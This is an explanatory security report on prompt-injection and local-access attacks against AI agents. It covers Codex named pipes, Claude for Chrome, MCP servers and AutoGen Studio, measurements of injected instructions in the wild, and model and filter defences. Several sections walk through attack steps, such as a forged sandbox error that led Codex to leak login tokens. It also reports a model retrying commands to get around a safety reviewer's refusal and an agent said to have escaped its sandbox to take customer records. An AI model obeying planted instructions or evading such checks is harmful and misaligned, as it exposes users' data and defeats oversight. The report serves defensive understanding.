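Cymulate's *OpenAI Codex CLI Named Pipe Vulnerability* describes two mistakes in this arrangement. The pipes' permissions gave full control to "Everyone", a Windows group that includes every account on the computer, and the main program did not check which program had connected. Each pipe accepted only one connection, so an impostor that connected first would shut out the real runner. The pipes' names contained a random number, but any user could find them by listing the open pipes.

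Cymulate, which sells security testing software, demonstrated a theft on a computer with two users. The attacker had an ordinary account with no access to the victim's files:

1. The attacker's program watched the list of pipes. When the victim asked Codex for something that required a command, new pipes appeared, and the attacker's program connected before the runner did.
2. The program sent a false error message in place of the command's output. The message claimed that the sandbox's security session had expired and that Codex had to run a particular command to renew it.
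3. The model treated the message as genuine and requested that command. This time the attacker's program left the pipes alone, so the real runner could carry it out.
4. The command read the file that holds the victim's Codex login tokens and wrote the contents to another pipe, which the attacker had opened.

One of the stolen tokens gave access to the victim's OpenAI account, and another could obtain new access after the session had ended.

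The sandbox restricted the command but didn't prevent the theft. According to Wiesen, a sandboxed command should be able to read whatever the developer can read, which included the token file. The firewall could block the internet, but the data only had to reach another program on the same computer. Windows also checked that both the sandbox account and at least one identity on a second list had permission before it let the command write anything. "Everyone" was on that list, and the attacker had given Everyone access to the receiving pipe, so the write passed both checks.

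Cymulate rates the flaw's severity at 8.5 out of 10. But the attacker needed an account on the same Windows computer, so a laptop with a single user was much less exposed than a shared build machine or remote desktop server. Cymulate doesn't report how often the model acted on the false error. Even if it never did, the attacker could still have blocked ordinary commands or falsified their results.

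OpenAI received the report on 18 February 2026 and released a fix on 24 April. Codex now limits the pipes to the sandbox account, and the main program confirms that the connected program is the exact runner it started. The second change matters because commands also use the sandbox account, so a program left running by an earlier command might otherwise still have taken the runner's place. Neither change protects against a planted instruction that reaches Codex in another way, such as in a source file.

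### Why "localhost" does not identify a sender

Programs on the same computer can also communicate through localhost, the network address a computer uses for itself. The user's browser runs a web page's scripts on that computer, so a script written by a stranger can try to contact a service on localhost, which then receives a local connection. Developers have often assumed that any local connection comes from the user, because other computers can't connect to a service that listens only on localhost.

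In 2025, Oligo Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in the MCP Inspector, the MCP project's tool for testing servers (CVE-2025-49596). The Inspector included a local service that could start programs and didn't check who was calling it. A malicious web page could therefore run commands on the computer of a developer who visited it. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw by requiring a secret token and checking which site a request came from.

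A password helps less if the service exempts local connections from some security checks. The ClawJacked vulnerability, which Oasis Security disclosed in February 2026, affected OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw limited wrong password guesses, but not from local connections, so a script in a web page could keep guessing. Once it had the password, the script could register as a trusted device, because OpenClaw approved local devices without asking the user. It could then control the agent. OpenClaw's developers released a fix within a day.

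Checking which site a request came from is more useful, since browsers label such requests with the site whose page made them. In June 2026, however, Microsoft described AutoJack, an attack that got past this check in AutoGen Studio, its experimental tool for building agents. Microsoft's researchers ran AutoGen Studio on the same computer as a test agent that summarised web pages:

1. The test agent opened the attacker's page in its own browser.
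2. A script in the page connected to AutoGen Studio's MCP service on localhost. The service accepted only connections labelled as local, and this one passed.
3. The service did not ask for a login. AutoGen Studio's general login check skipped MCP connections because the MCP service was supposed to check them itself, but its developers had not written that check.
4. The service was designed to start local MCP servers, and it took the command for doing so from the address the script had requested. It ran the attacker's command with the developer's privileges, which in this test opened Calculator.

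Microsoft attributes the second step to the agent's browser being on the same computer. That explanation seems incomplete, because a browser normally labels a request with the site the page came from, wherever the browser runs. The label is also unreliable for agents, because many can run code or fetch pages without a browser, and a program that does so can set the label to anything.

In this attack, the model only opened the page, and the script did everything else. A model that never followed planted instructions would therefore have been just as exposed. The theft from Codex, by contrast, depended on the model treating the false error as real.

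AutoJack put few people at risk, because it affected only developers who built AutoGen Studio from the code on GitHub after the MCP service was added and before the fix. Microsoft inspected the published package and confirmed that it didn't contain the service. The fixed code requires a login where the developer has configured one, and no longer accepts a start command in the address. Microsoft advises developers to protect local services with authentication and to run browsing agents under a separate account or in a container.

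The Model Context Protocol security guidance recommends that local MCP servers use standard input and output, which limits access to just the client. The host sets up these streams when it starts the server. Unlike the Codex pipes, they have no public name that another program could look up. A local server that uses HTTP should require a token or use a local socket with restricted access.

A localhost address doesn't show which program is listening there either. When an employee signs in to a remote server, the sign-in service may send an authorisation code to a localhost address where the client should be waiting. The guidance warns that a malicious program can claim to be a well-known client and give a localhost address that it is listening on. The employee sees the familiar name and approves the request, and the attacker's program receives the code.

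### Two ways into Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome, also called Claude in Chrome, is a browser extension from Anthropic that lets Claude read and act on web pages, including sites where the user is already logged in. Anthropic took it out of beta for all paid plans in August 2026, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). Earlier that year, researchers had found two ways for other software to send the extension instructions.

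The first was a named pipe that other local programs, such as Claude Code, use to control the extension. Hand (2026), in *How we hijacked a browser through Claude's Chrome extension*, found that this pipe did not check which program had connected. Its permissions were stricter than those of the Codex pipes and gave full access only to the user's own account, administrators and Windows itself. But any program running as the user could still send commands to take screenshots, click, type and run scripts in open pages. These commands went directly to the extension's tools without requiring the model's approval.

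The extension asked for the user's approval before acting on a new website, but Hand got around this by editing the file where it stored earlier approvals. Nothing in the file proved that an approval had come from the user, so the extension accepted a false one. Hand's test program could then copy a site's cookies, which may let an attacker into the user's account without a password. The program worked in an existing tab, so no new window appeared.

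The security company Manifold Security found the second way, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in July. The attacker needs another browser extension that can run scripts on claude.ai, Claude's website. A click on a particular button there makes Claude for Chrome open a ready-made task. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check this, so a script could create the button and click it.

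| | Local pipe | Forged click |
|---|---|---|
| Who could send orders | Any program running as the user or an administrator | Any extension able to run scripts on claude.ai |
| What Claude for Chrome checked | The account's permissions, through Windows | Whether the task was on a fixed list |
| What the attacker could request | Any of the extension's browser tools | Nine tasks, including reading email, a document or the calendar |
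| Whether the user had to approve | Yes for each new site, but a program could forge the approval | Yes by default, but not in "Act without asking" mode |

Two earlier flaws had let attackers send their own prompts to Claude for Chrome. Koi's *ShadowPrompt* describes one, since patched, that any website could exploit. Other extensions could exploit the second, ClaudeBleed, because Claude for Chrome trusted messages from claude.ai without checking which script had sent them. In May, as part of its response to ClaudeBleed, Anthropic introduced the list of nine tasks, which stopped attackers from writing their own instructions. The Hacker News doesn't describe how an attacker would collect what Claude read. Manifold had therefore shown that another extension could start an unauthorised read, which is a serious flaw, but had not shown a complete theft.

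Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News inspected the version released in early July, found the same code, and reported no patch as of 14 July. Manifold proposed a one-line fix that would reject clicks made by scripts. This would stop the forged clicks, but an extension that can alter the page might still trick a user into clicking the button.

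Manifold also found that a setting in the address of Claude's side panel could turn off approvals. Only Claude for Chrome could set that address, so Anthropic did not treat this as a vulnerability. Manifold was concerned that a future flaw might let another program set the address, and the forged click would then no longer need approval.

Other browser assistants have had similar weaknesses. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes how Forever Security demonstrated them on five products, including Claude for Chrome. Each assistant accepted commands from one trusted web page, which for Chrome's was Google's Gemini site. The researchers' extension inserted its own code into that page, using two permissions that many ordinary extensions have. The assistants could identify the site a command came from, but not whose code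 had sent it.

What the extension could do depended on what each vendor had let its assistant do. In Chrome and Perplexity's Comet browser, it could read files on the computer, and in Chrome it could also turn on the camera. Google fixed its flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge in July. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude for Chrome come from Forever Security's own account, and there is no report of attackers using any of the five flaws against real victims.

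### What does an attacker on the same computer gain?

Anthropic's bug bounty programme closed Hand's report because the attacker must already be running code on the user's computer. There is a good case for that decision, since malware running as the user can do serious harm without the pipe. It can usually open the user's files, and Hand found that Claude for Chrome stored its login tokens unencrypted in one of them. The pipe would also be hard to secure against such malware. Hand suggests requiring a secret token for each session, but malware might be able to steal that too.

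The pipe could still help an attacker, mostly by making an attack more convenient and easier to conceal. It provides ready-made control of a browser where the user is already logged in, and security software might not recognise commands from a genuine extension as an attack.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to the Codex flaw, because the attacker there was a different user who couldn't open the victim's files. It doesn't apply to AutoJack or ClawJacked either, because a web page can't normally start programs on a visitor's computer, and in those attacks it gained that ability through a local service. Browser extensions are harder to judge because their permissions vary. An extension that can already read every site the user visits gains little by making Claude read the user's email, but one that can run scripts only on claude.ai gains influence over accounts it had no permission to touch.

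An extension can also gain control of another computer. *ThisBash Escape*, by Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, describes an attack on Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop. Weizman found that an extension able to control claude.ai could send tasks through Dispatch as though they came from the user. In the demonstration, the extension asked Claude to install an unfamiliar software package. When Claude hesitated, the extension sent reassurances in the user's voice and clicked the approval buttons itself. Claude then installed the package, which opened Calculator.

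If an employee had signed in to the same Claude account at home and at work, a malicious extension on the home computer could have run programs on the work laptop. The approval step offered no protection because it appeared on a page that the extension controlled. To be effective, it would have to appear on the computer receiving the task or on another device that the extension could not control.

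Anthropic acknowledged that the report was valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October 2026. On 4 November, Weizman argued that the underlying problem would remain because two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, also let a website direct an agent on the user's computer. Weizman said the same attack works on both but had not yet published the details.

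### Stolen session identifiers and handles

A remote server receives requests over a network, so it can't rely on local account permissions to identify the sender. *The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, explains that before the July 2026 revision, an attacker who obtained a session identifier could impersonate the user. This worked if the server accepted the identifier as proof of identity without also checking the caller's login.

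An attacker could also use a stolen session identifier to reach the model. If a service ran several copies of a server and kept messages for clients in a shared queue labelled only by session, someone with the identifier could add a message to the queue, and the server would deliver it to the victim's client as its own. Like the false output in Codex, the message could then enter the model's context as the result of a trusted tool.

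Servers running the older version of MCP still have this risk. Newer ones may issue handles instead, such as the identifier for the shopping basket. The Model Context Protocol guidance warns of "state handle hijacking", in which someone uses a handle that belongs to another user. For example, a server for expense claims might give an employee's draft the handle `claim_1042`. The employee could guess that `claim_1041` also exists and request it. If the server checks only the handle, it returns a colleague's claim.

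The guidance recommends random handles that nobody could guess, and suggests making them expire. More importantly, the server should store each handle with its owner's identity, taken from a verified login. A request for someone else's claim would then fail even with the correct handle.

Prompt injection can reach handles more easily than it could reach session identifiers. Backslash Security points out that a session identifier travelled in a message header, whereas a handle is a tool argument that the model can see. A planted instruction might make the agent send a handle to the attacker or use one that the attacker supplies. In the second case, an attacker could create a workspace on a document service and put its handle in a support ticket, along with instructions to save a report there. The victim's agent would then save the report in the attacker's workspace.

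*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) calls a handle that someone plants or reads this way "a valid credential", which is true only if the server skips the ownership check. The guidance forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication. An ownership check would stop both stolen and planted handles, unless the service deliberately let the two users share a workspace.

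Zavodchik and colleagues identify two related dangers. A server can pause a long task, perhaps to wait for a person's approval, and give the client a record of the task's state to return later. A dishonest client could alter that record to refer to another customer's task. Clients can also attach their own data to a message, including a false claim that the sender is an administrator. The server has to verify the returned record and ignore identity claims in the attached data. The specification includes a warning to verify the record, but developers have to choose the method. Zavodchik and colleagues wrote before the final version of the specification appeared, and they describe possible attacks, not incidents.

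### Servers that do not tell callers apart

Some servers don't distinguish between callers, with or without handles. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this "caller identity confusion". A server obtains access to another service for one user and then uses that access for anyone who sends it a call. One server they found logged in to Slack once, with a powerful token, and reused that login for every later call. Anyone who could reach the server could read or post messages through it. Slack would receive valid credentials each time and couldn't detect that the caller had changed.

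The researchers wrote a program that traced each tool's code to sensitive operations, such as opening a file or running a command, and looked for a check on the caller. Where the code was unclear, the program called the tool to check. It flagged 2,846 of 6,137 servers, or 46.4%. The researchers list another 2,554 as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Excluding those, the program flagged 52.7%. In tests on a sample of projects, its error rates for detecting authorisation ranged from 4.2% to 9.9%, depending on the programming language and the type of error.

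Popular servers were no more secure. Of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, only 23 counted as secure.

The study assumes that the attacker can send calls to the server, so its figures don't show how many MCP servers an attacker could exploit in practice. The researchers tested both local and remote servers through a program that made them reachable. A local server that communicates through standard input and output usually has only one client, so it may not need to tell callers apart. This probably explains some of the 1,279 flagged servers that had no authorisation check. Such a local server would become dangerous if a company put it on its network for several teams to share.

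Researchers who separately checked 87 popular MCP-related projects found that eight had authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. Others had already reported the flaws in two of the eight, and the developers of at least two more have since fixed theirs.

Huang and colleagues blame the way developers build servers, not the MCP specification, which leaves developers to decide how long an authorisation lasts and whom it covers. They recommend tying each authorisation to the caller that obtained it and requesting authorisation again for each new caller. This would stop a stranger's program from using the agent's connections, but it wouldn't stop a planted instruction, because an agent that follows one is still the authorised caller.

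## Have attackers stolen company data this way?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, mostly on test accounts or their own computers. The public evidence on how often criminals use the same methods against companies falls into four grades.

The lowest is the laboratory demonstration, in which researchers attack a target they set up themselves. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (August 2026), for example, Gibney hid instructions in emails and gave the emails to a single summarising program that had no safeguards. Such a test shows that a method can work under conditions the researchers chose.

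A flaw in a live product is stronger evidence, because companies were using the product while the flaw was open. Researchers often find such flaws. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July.

An attempt counts as seen in the wild only if someone other than a researcher put instructions where a real AI system might read them. In March 2026, *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported cases on the web. In one, a scam page contained hidden text meant to persuade AI advertisement reviewers to approve it. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

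The highest grade is a confirmed loss, which means a victim, a regulator or an investigator has established that the attack caused company data to reach an outsider.

| Grade | Case | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | WhatsApp chats sent to an attacker's number | Invariant Labs set up both sides |
| Laboratory demonstration | Bank balance passed to a weather server | The account belonged to a researcher |
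| Laboratory demonstration | Supabase support ticket | General Analysis built the application |
| Flaw in a live product | EchoLeak | Microsoft fixed it and found no sign of use against customers |
| Flaw in a live product | SearchLeak | Microsoft fixed it, and Varonis reported no victims |
| Flaw in a live product | Copilot Studio | Microsoft fixed it, and Zenity had attacked only a replica agent |
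| Flaw in a live product | False Sentry error reports | Tenet sent the reports, as a test |
| Attempt seen in the wild | Scam page for AI advertisement reviewers | A real scam, but not aimed at company data |
| Attempt seen in the wild | Phishing emails with hidden instructions | Real emails, found by Barracuda |
| Attempt seen in the wild | `postmark-mcp` | A real malicious server, but no named company has confirmed a loss |
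| Confirmed loss by prompt injection | None found | |

The GitHub demonstration falls between the first two grades. Invariant Labs used real products but a test account, and the attack did not rely on a bug in GitHub's code.

### Planted instructions on the public web

The largest counts of real attempts come from web pages, because anyone can search them. In April 2026 Google described its search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion pages a month. Software picked out pages containing well-known prompt injection phrases, Google's Gemini model classified each text by purpose, and people checked the results. Most of the early matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases.

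Many of the remaining texts were pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, or efforts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. Google found only a few texts aimed at stealing data, and the example the company published was a website author's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the theft methods researchers published in 2025.

Google repeated the search on several versions of the archive and found a 32% rise in malicious texts between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the number of pages behind this percentage, so the rise could have been from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The malicious category also includes commands to delete files, so the increase may not have been in attempted theft. Google did not measure whether any agent obeyed these texts or leaked data.

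For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and reviewed every match. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Site operators had planted about 80% of these instructions on their own sites.

Results from two more search services brought the total to 15,387 planted instructions. The largest group, 8,469 instructions, was meant to make a model produce garbage, and another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyright. Only 13 were meant to extract information from the AI system, of which nine were for obtaining the system's standing instructions and four were for obtaining secrets.

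Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obey such texts by asking 13 models to summarise 100 of the affected pages, each in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs. Some of the apparent resistance came from failed runs. About a quarter of the runs that used the website's complete response ended in an error, mostly because the input was too long. The models only wrote summaries, so the test could not show whether an agent with access to company data would have sent any of it out.

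Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which Forcepoint published in April 2026, describes a much smaller collection of texts, found on ten live websites. One was meant to obtain an API key, a credential that one program uses to access another. Others were meant to trigger a $5,000 payment, solicit a donation or delete files, and several were meant only to change or suppress a model's answer. The text aimed at the API key also included an instruction not to reveal "the flag". In security competitions, that is the hidden answer to a puzzle, so the author may have been trying to stop AI models from solving one.

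Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but identifies no agent that acted and no victim who lost money or data. The ten texts are good evidence that people are trying this, some with plainly criminal aims, but they are not evidence that anything was stolen.

All three searches relied on familiar phrases and public pages, so they would probably miss an attack on a particular company. The EchoLeak email, for example, was worded like a request to a person and would not appear in a public archive. Khodayari and colleagues add that a website could show planted instructions to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else.

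### Detections and criminal tools

A security company that screens its customers' prompts can observe traffic that never appears on the public web. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reported that detections of long malicious texts rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed. Check Point inferred that indirect prompt injection was increasing, because instructions planted in documents and other content tend to be longer than those an attacker types.

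That is plausible, but length is weak evidence of where a text came from. Someone trying to talk a chatbot out of its rules can also paste in several paragraphs. New customers or a more sensitive detector could also raise the count. The public summary gives no figures for how many agents obeyed or how often data left the company, and a detection may well mean the software blocked the text.

Criminals have also begun to sell tools for planting instructions. Proofpoint, an email-security company, found advertisements on closed forums for programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. News coverage of these offers in August 2026 drew on *Notes from Underground*, which Proofpoint published in July.

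The calendar tool relies on some calendars adding an invitation before the recipient accepts it. An assistant that summarises the week's meetings could then read instructions in the invitation without the employee opening anything. In Proofpoint's example, the instructions were for the agent to upload data to a place the attacker controlled.

Another tool produced a PDF that looked like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement but contained an instruction to send out spreadsheets. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus products, found nothing wrong with the PDF, which contained no malicious code. But Proofpoint thought it debatable whether an agent would process the instruction, given where the tool had placed it in the file.

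Proofpoint observed tools for sale and samples of their output, and called the techniques experimental. It did not report any agent obeying the samples or any data leaving a company. Underhill noted in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (November 2026) that Proofpoint had not established that the techniques were widely exploited. Proofpoint's explanation is that tricking people still works so well that criminals have little reason to change their methods.

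### Has anyone confirmed a theft?

A search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no theft of company data that a victim, regulator or investigator had confirmed as the result of prompt injection. This does not prove that none has occurred. Attacks on the automated systems that build and publish software, including a February 2026 incident involving the coding agent Cline, need separate checking. An agent in such a system may leak a publishing key instead of customer records. Microsoft's incident response team reported tool poisoning against company agents in 2026 but did not identify any victims.

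Several confirmed or reported breaches involved AI agents in a different role. WorkOS, which makes software for developers, disclosed in November 2026 that an outsider had taken customer records from an internal sales tool. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026), a security researcher then came forward and said that an AI agent they had been testing, built to find security weaknesses, had escaped its isolated environment. The agent was the intruder in this case, rather than an authorised WorkOS agent that someone had hijacked.

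The same distinction applies to two other cases. In September, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) reported that an AI agent had allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described one operator who used agents to compromise 27 organisations. These cases are evidence that AI can help attackers break in. Companies can defend against such attacks mostly with ordinary access control, but a hijacked company agent has already passed those checks.

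The nearest thing to a confirmed loss is the `postmark-mcp` theft, but there the server's own code copied the emails, without any prompt injection.

### Why an exposed server is not a stolen database

Counts of MCP servers on the open internet often appear beside reports of attacks, but they don't measure attacks. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found 12,520 MCP services at 8,758 internet addresses on 28 April 2026. Censys, which maps systems connected to the internet, asked each service which tools it offered but never ran one, so it did not test whether the tools worked or led to real data.

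Censys classed 1,056 of the services as giving access to databases and 687 as offering control of a computer, and about 90 had tools with names such as `run_command`. Others looked much less dangerous, including those that provided news or market prices, which an operator may want to make public, and the 1,141 that advertised nothing. Censys concluded that one server, which appeared to be leaking many API keys, was most likely a fabricated test or a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set up to attract attackers.

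Censys's count had passed 21,000 servers by 6 May. It had started scanning only on 24 April, so much of the increase may be existing servers it had not yet found. Forkast later reported 21,000 servers and 687 with an open command line. These figures match Censys's but seem to combine two dates, since the 687 come from the April count. Censys classified those 687 by the names of their tools.

Other counts differ widely. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reported 1,862 exposed servers. The researchers checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without a login. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reported that another company, Bitsight, had found roughly 1,000 servers without authorisation. The counts come from different dates and methods, so they do not form a trend.

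An exposed server leads to theft only if it gives access to valuable data, its tools work for a stranger, and somebody uses them. To look for such use, GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, put several decoy MCP servers online, including one with a deliberately exposed key. It recorded no attack aimed specifically at MCP, according to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025). But the test took place more than a year ago and used only a few decoys.

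Exposed MCP servers that require no login are still worth securing, because an attacker who finds one can call it directly, without prompt injection. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes such servers, some belonging to Fortune 500 companies, that exposed employees' personal data and allowed changes to production systems.

Counts of flaws in server code can also overstate the risk. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used AI to search more than 19,000 collections of MCP server code, and found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable. Trend Micro still estimated that between 600 and 1,650 of the collections contained an exploitable flaw.

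### Exaggerated threats and unnoticed thefts

Most of these measurements come from companies that sell security products, and the companies' conclusions tend to go further than their data. Check Point described the rise in its detections as consistent with "a routine attack path", in a blog post that also listed the products it sells against such attacks. Gibney's write-up of a test on an unguarded program opens with the claim that indirect prompt injection has become a "field-deployed threat".

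Google and Forcepoint both found injected instructions on web pages, but neither identified a production system that obeyed them. News coverage can overstate such findings. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, wrote that the two companies had reported attacks "being executed against production AI systems".

Proofpoint sells email security and would gain from claiming that criminals have switched to these attacks, so its admission that they mostly have not deserves more weight. Google also had products to promote, but described the attempts it found as unsophisticated.

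There are equally good reasons to think some thefts are never publicly reported. WorkOS noticed its intruder on 30 October, five days after the first confirmed access, because of an unusually high number of database queries. A hijacked agent that sends out one contract in an ordinary tool call would cause no such spike. In Proofpoint's calendar example, the hidden text also included a command to delete the instructions afterwards, which would remove the best evidence of what had happened.

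Even when a company discovers the damage, it may not find the cause. If an agent leaks a password and the attacker uses it a month later, the company's records show a login with a valid password. An investigator would need a log of what the agent had read and sent to connect that login to the leak.

A lack of reported victims is stronger evidence of safety for some products than for others. Microsoft said it found no evidence of EchoLeak attacks, which is some reason to believe there were none, because the stolen data would have passed through its own service. But when a company combines MCP servers from several makers, each maker sees only the calls to its own server, and those calls look legitimate.

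## How well do current models and filters resist?

Most of the attacks on agents described so far worked only if the model followed the attacker's text. Developers try to prevent this by training the model to give instructions from some sources more authority than others, and by adding filters, separate programs that look for signs of an attack in what the model reads or does. Both defences have improved a great deal since 2024, but neither stops every attack, and an attacker who can keep trying is much more likely to succeed than one with a single attempt.

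### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described the basic method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). The developer's instructions rank highest and the user's come next. Text that a tool returns has no authority of its own, so the model should ignore any instruction in it that conflicts with what the developer or user wants.

The model learns this ranking from examples. To make one, researchers start with an ordinary task, such as summarising a web page, and a good answer to it. They then plant an instruction in the page and train the model to still give the original answer. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that answer more likely and the attacker's preferred answer less likely.

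The examples have to include strong attacks, and people can't write enough of them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company built to produce them automatically:

1. OpenAI sets up a scenario and decides what GPT-Red can control, such as the body of an email, part of a file or the output of a tool.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, observes how the target model responds, and tries again.
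3. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works. The target earns one when it resists and also completes the user's task.
4. Both models learn from the results, so GPT-Red has to find new attacks as its targets improve.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in mid-2026. Rewarding the target for completing the task matters because a model could otherwise learn to resist attacks by refusing to do anything. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability in GPT-5.6 and no increase in needless refusals.

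This training can greatly weaken a known attack without eliminating it. An early version of GPT-Red discovered what OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, named after the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in the newer family.

No amount of such training can guarantee that a model will resist injection. The training examples cover a tiny share of the texts an attacker could write, and nobody can prove how a large model will respond to the rest. Some cases also have no clear ranking of instructions, such as the shared inbox whose emails contain requests that the agent is supposed to carry out. Ranking fails too when the attacker's text arrives in a trusted position, as in the SearchLeak attack, where it replaced the user's request.

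### Filters before, during and after

An input filter checks a web page, email or tool result before the model processes it. To build one, developers train a classifier, usually a much smaller model, on malicious and harmless texts so that it can score new ones. They then choose a score above which the software blocks the text or warns the agent. Anthropic runs such classifiers on the untrusted content that enters its browser agent's context.

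A probe is a small classifier that runs while the model is reading. It takes the model's internal calculations as input, rather than the text, and looks for patterns that have accompanied past attacks.

Other filters check what the agent is about to do. In Codex, Auto-review uses a second model to assess certain commands before they run outside the sandbox. It blocks any command the model rates unsafe and instructs the agent not to try anything similar. This can stop a theft even if the agent has already followed the attacker's instructions.

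A reviewer of this kind is weaker if the agent keeps looking for a way past it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, includes a test of what agents do after a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none of its runs.

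A filter's threshold is a compromise between missed attacks and false alarms, and it is hard to set because attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about one public web page in 124,000. A filter that caught every such page but also flagged 1% of harmless ones would raise about 1,240 false alarms for each real case. A company would probably then raise the threshold, which would make the filter miss more attacks.

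Developers hope that a filter will catch attacks the model's training misses, but an attack worded like an ordinary business request may get past both. The EchoLeak email was worded this way to pass Microsoft's classifier. If a filter missed 10% of attacks and the model followed 1%, only 0.1% would succeed against both, provided the two defences failed independently. The share would be higher if attacks that got past the filter were also more likely to fool the model.

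### From fixed attacks to attackers who adapt

Early tests made many of these defences look stronger than they were. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, became a standard way to compare defences. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging service Slack, and contains 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. Each security test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill while a file contains instructions to send money to the attacker. A program then checks the simulated bank to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether it paid the attacker.

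When AgentDojo appeared, attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and adding a program to detect attacks reduced this to 8%. But a defence can score well by recognising the wording of a test's attacks, and a real attacker who fails with one wording can try another. AgentDojo was designed for others to add stronger attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks for each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The defences included special training, filters and protective instructions. People wrote some of the attacks, and programs generated others by repeatedly changing the text in response to the results. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to keep that rate near zero.

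These researchers gave themselves advantages a thief might lack, such as knowledge of the defence and many attempts. This is a reasonable test because attackers can study a popular product for months, but the 90% figure applies to attacks by a determined expert, not to the average malicious email.

Developers now use adaptive attackers in both training and testing. OpenAI has retired two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models scored too well on them for the results to be useful.

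Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The paper's authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants attacked agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user.

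Participants in the competition made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models are now old, but the competition is still informative about attackers because some strategies worked in about half of the scenarios and on models from several companies.

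Automated attackers may be stronger than human ones. OpenAI built its own copy of the competition's scenarios and compared GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 with those of human testers. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the human testers in 13%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts each side made, so some of the gap may come from GPT-Red making more attempts, which a criminal with a capable model could also do.

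### Why the number of attempts matters

Sending a malicious email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can send hundreds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table applies the formula to four success rates:

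| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% | 31.9% | 97.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.21% | 2.1% | 19.0% | 87.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

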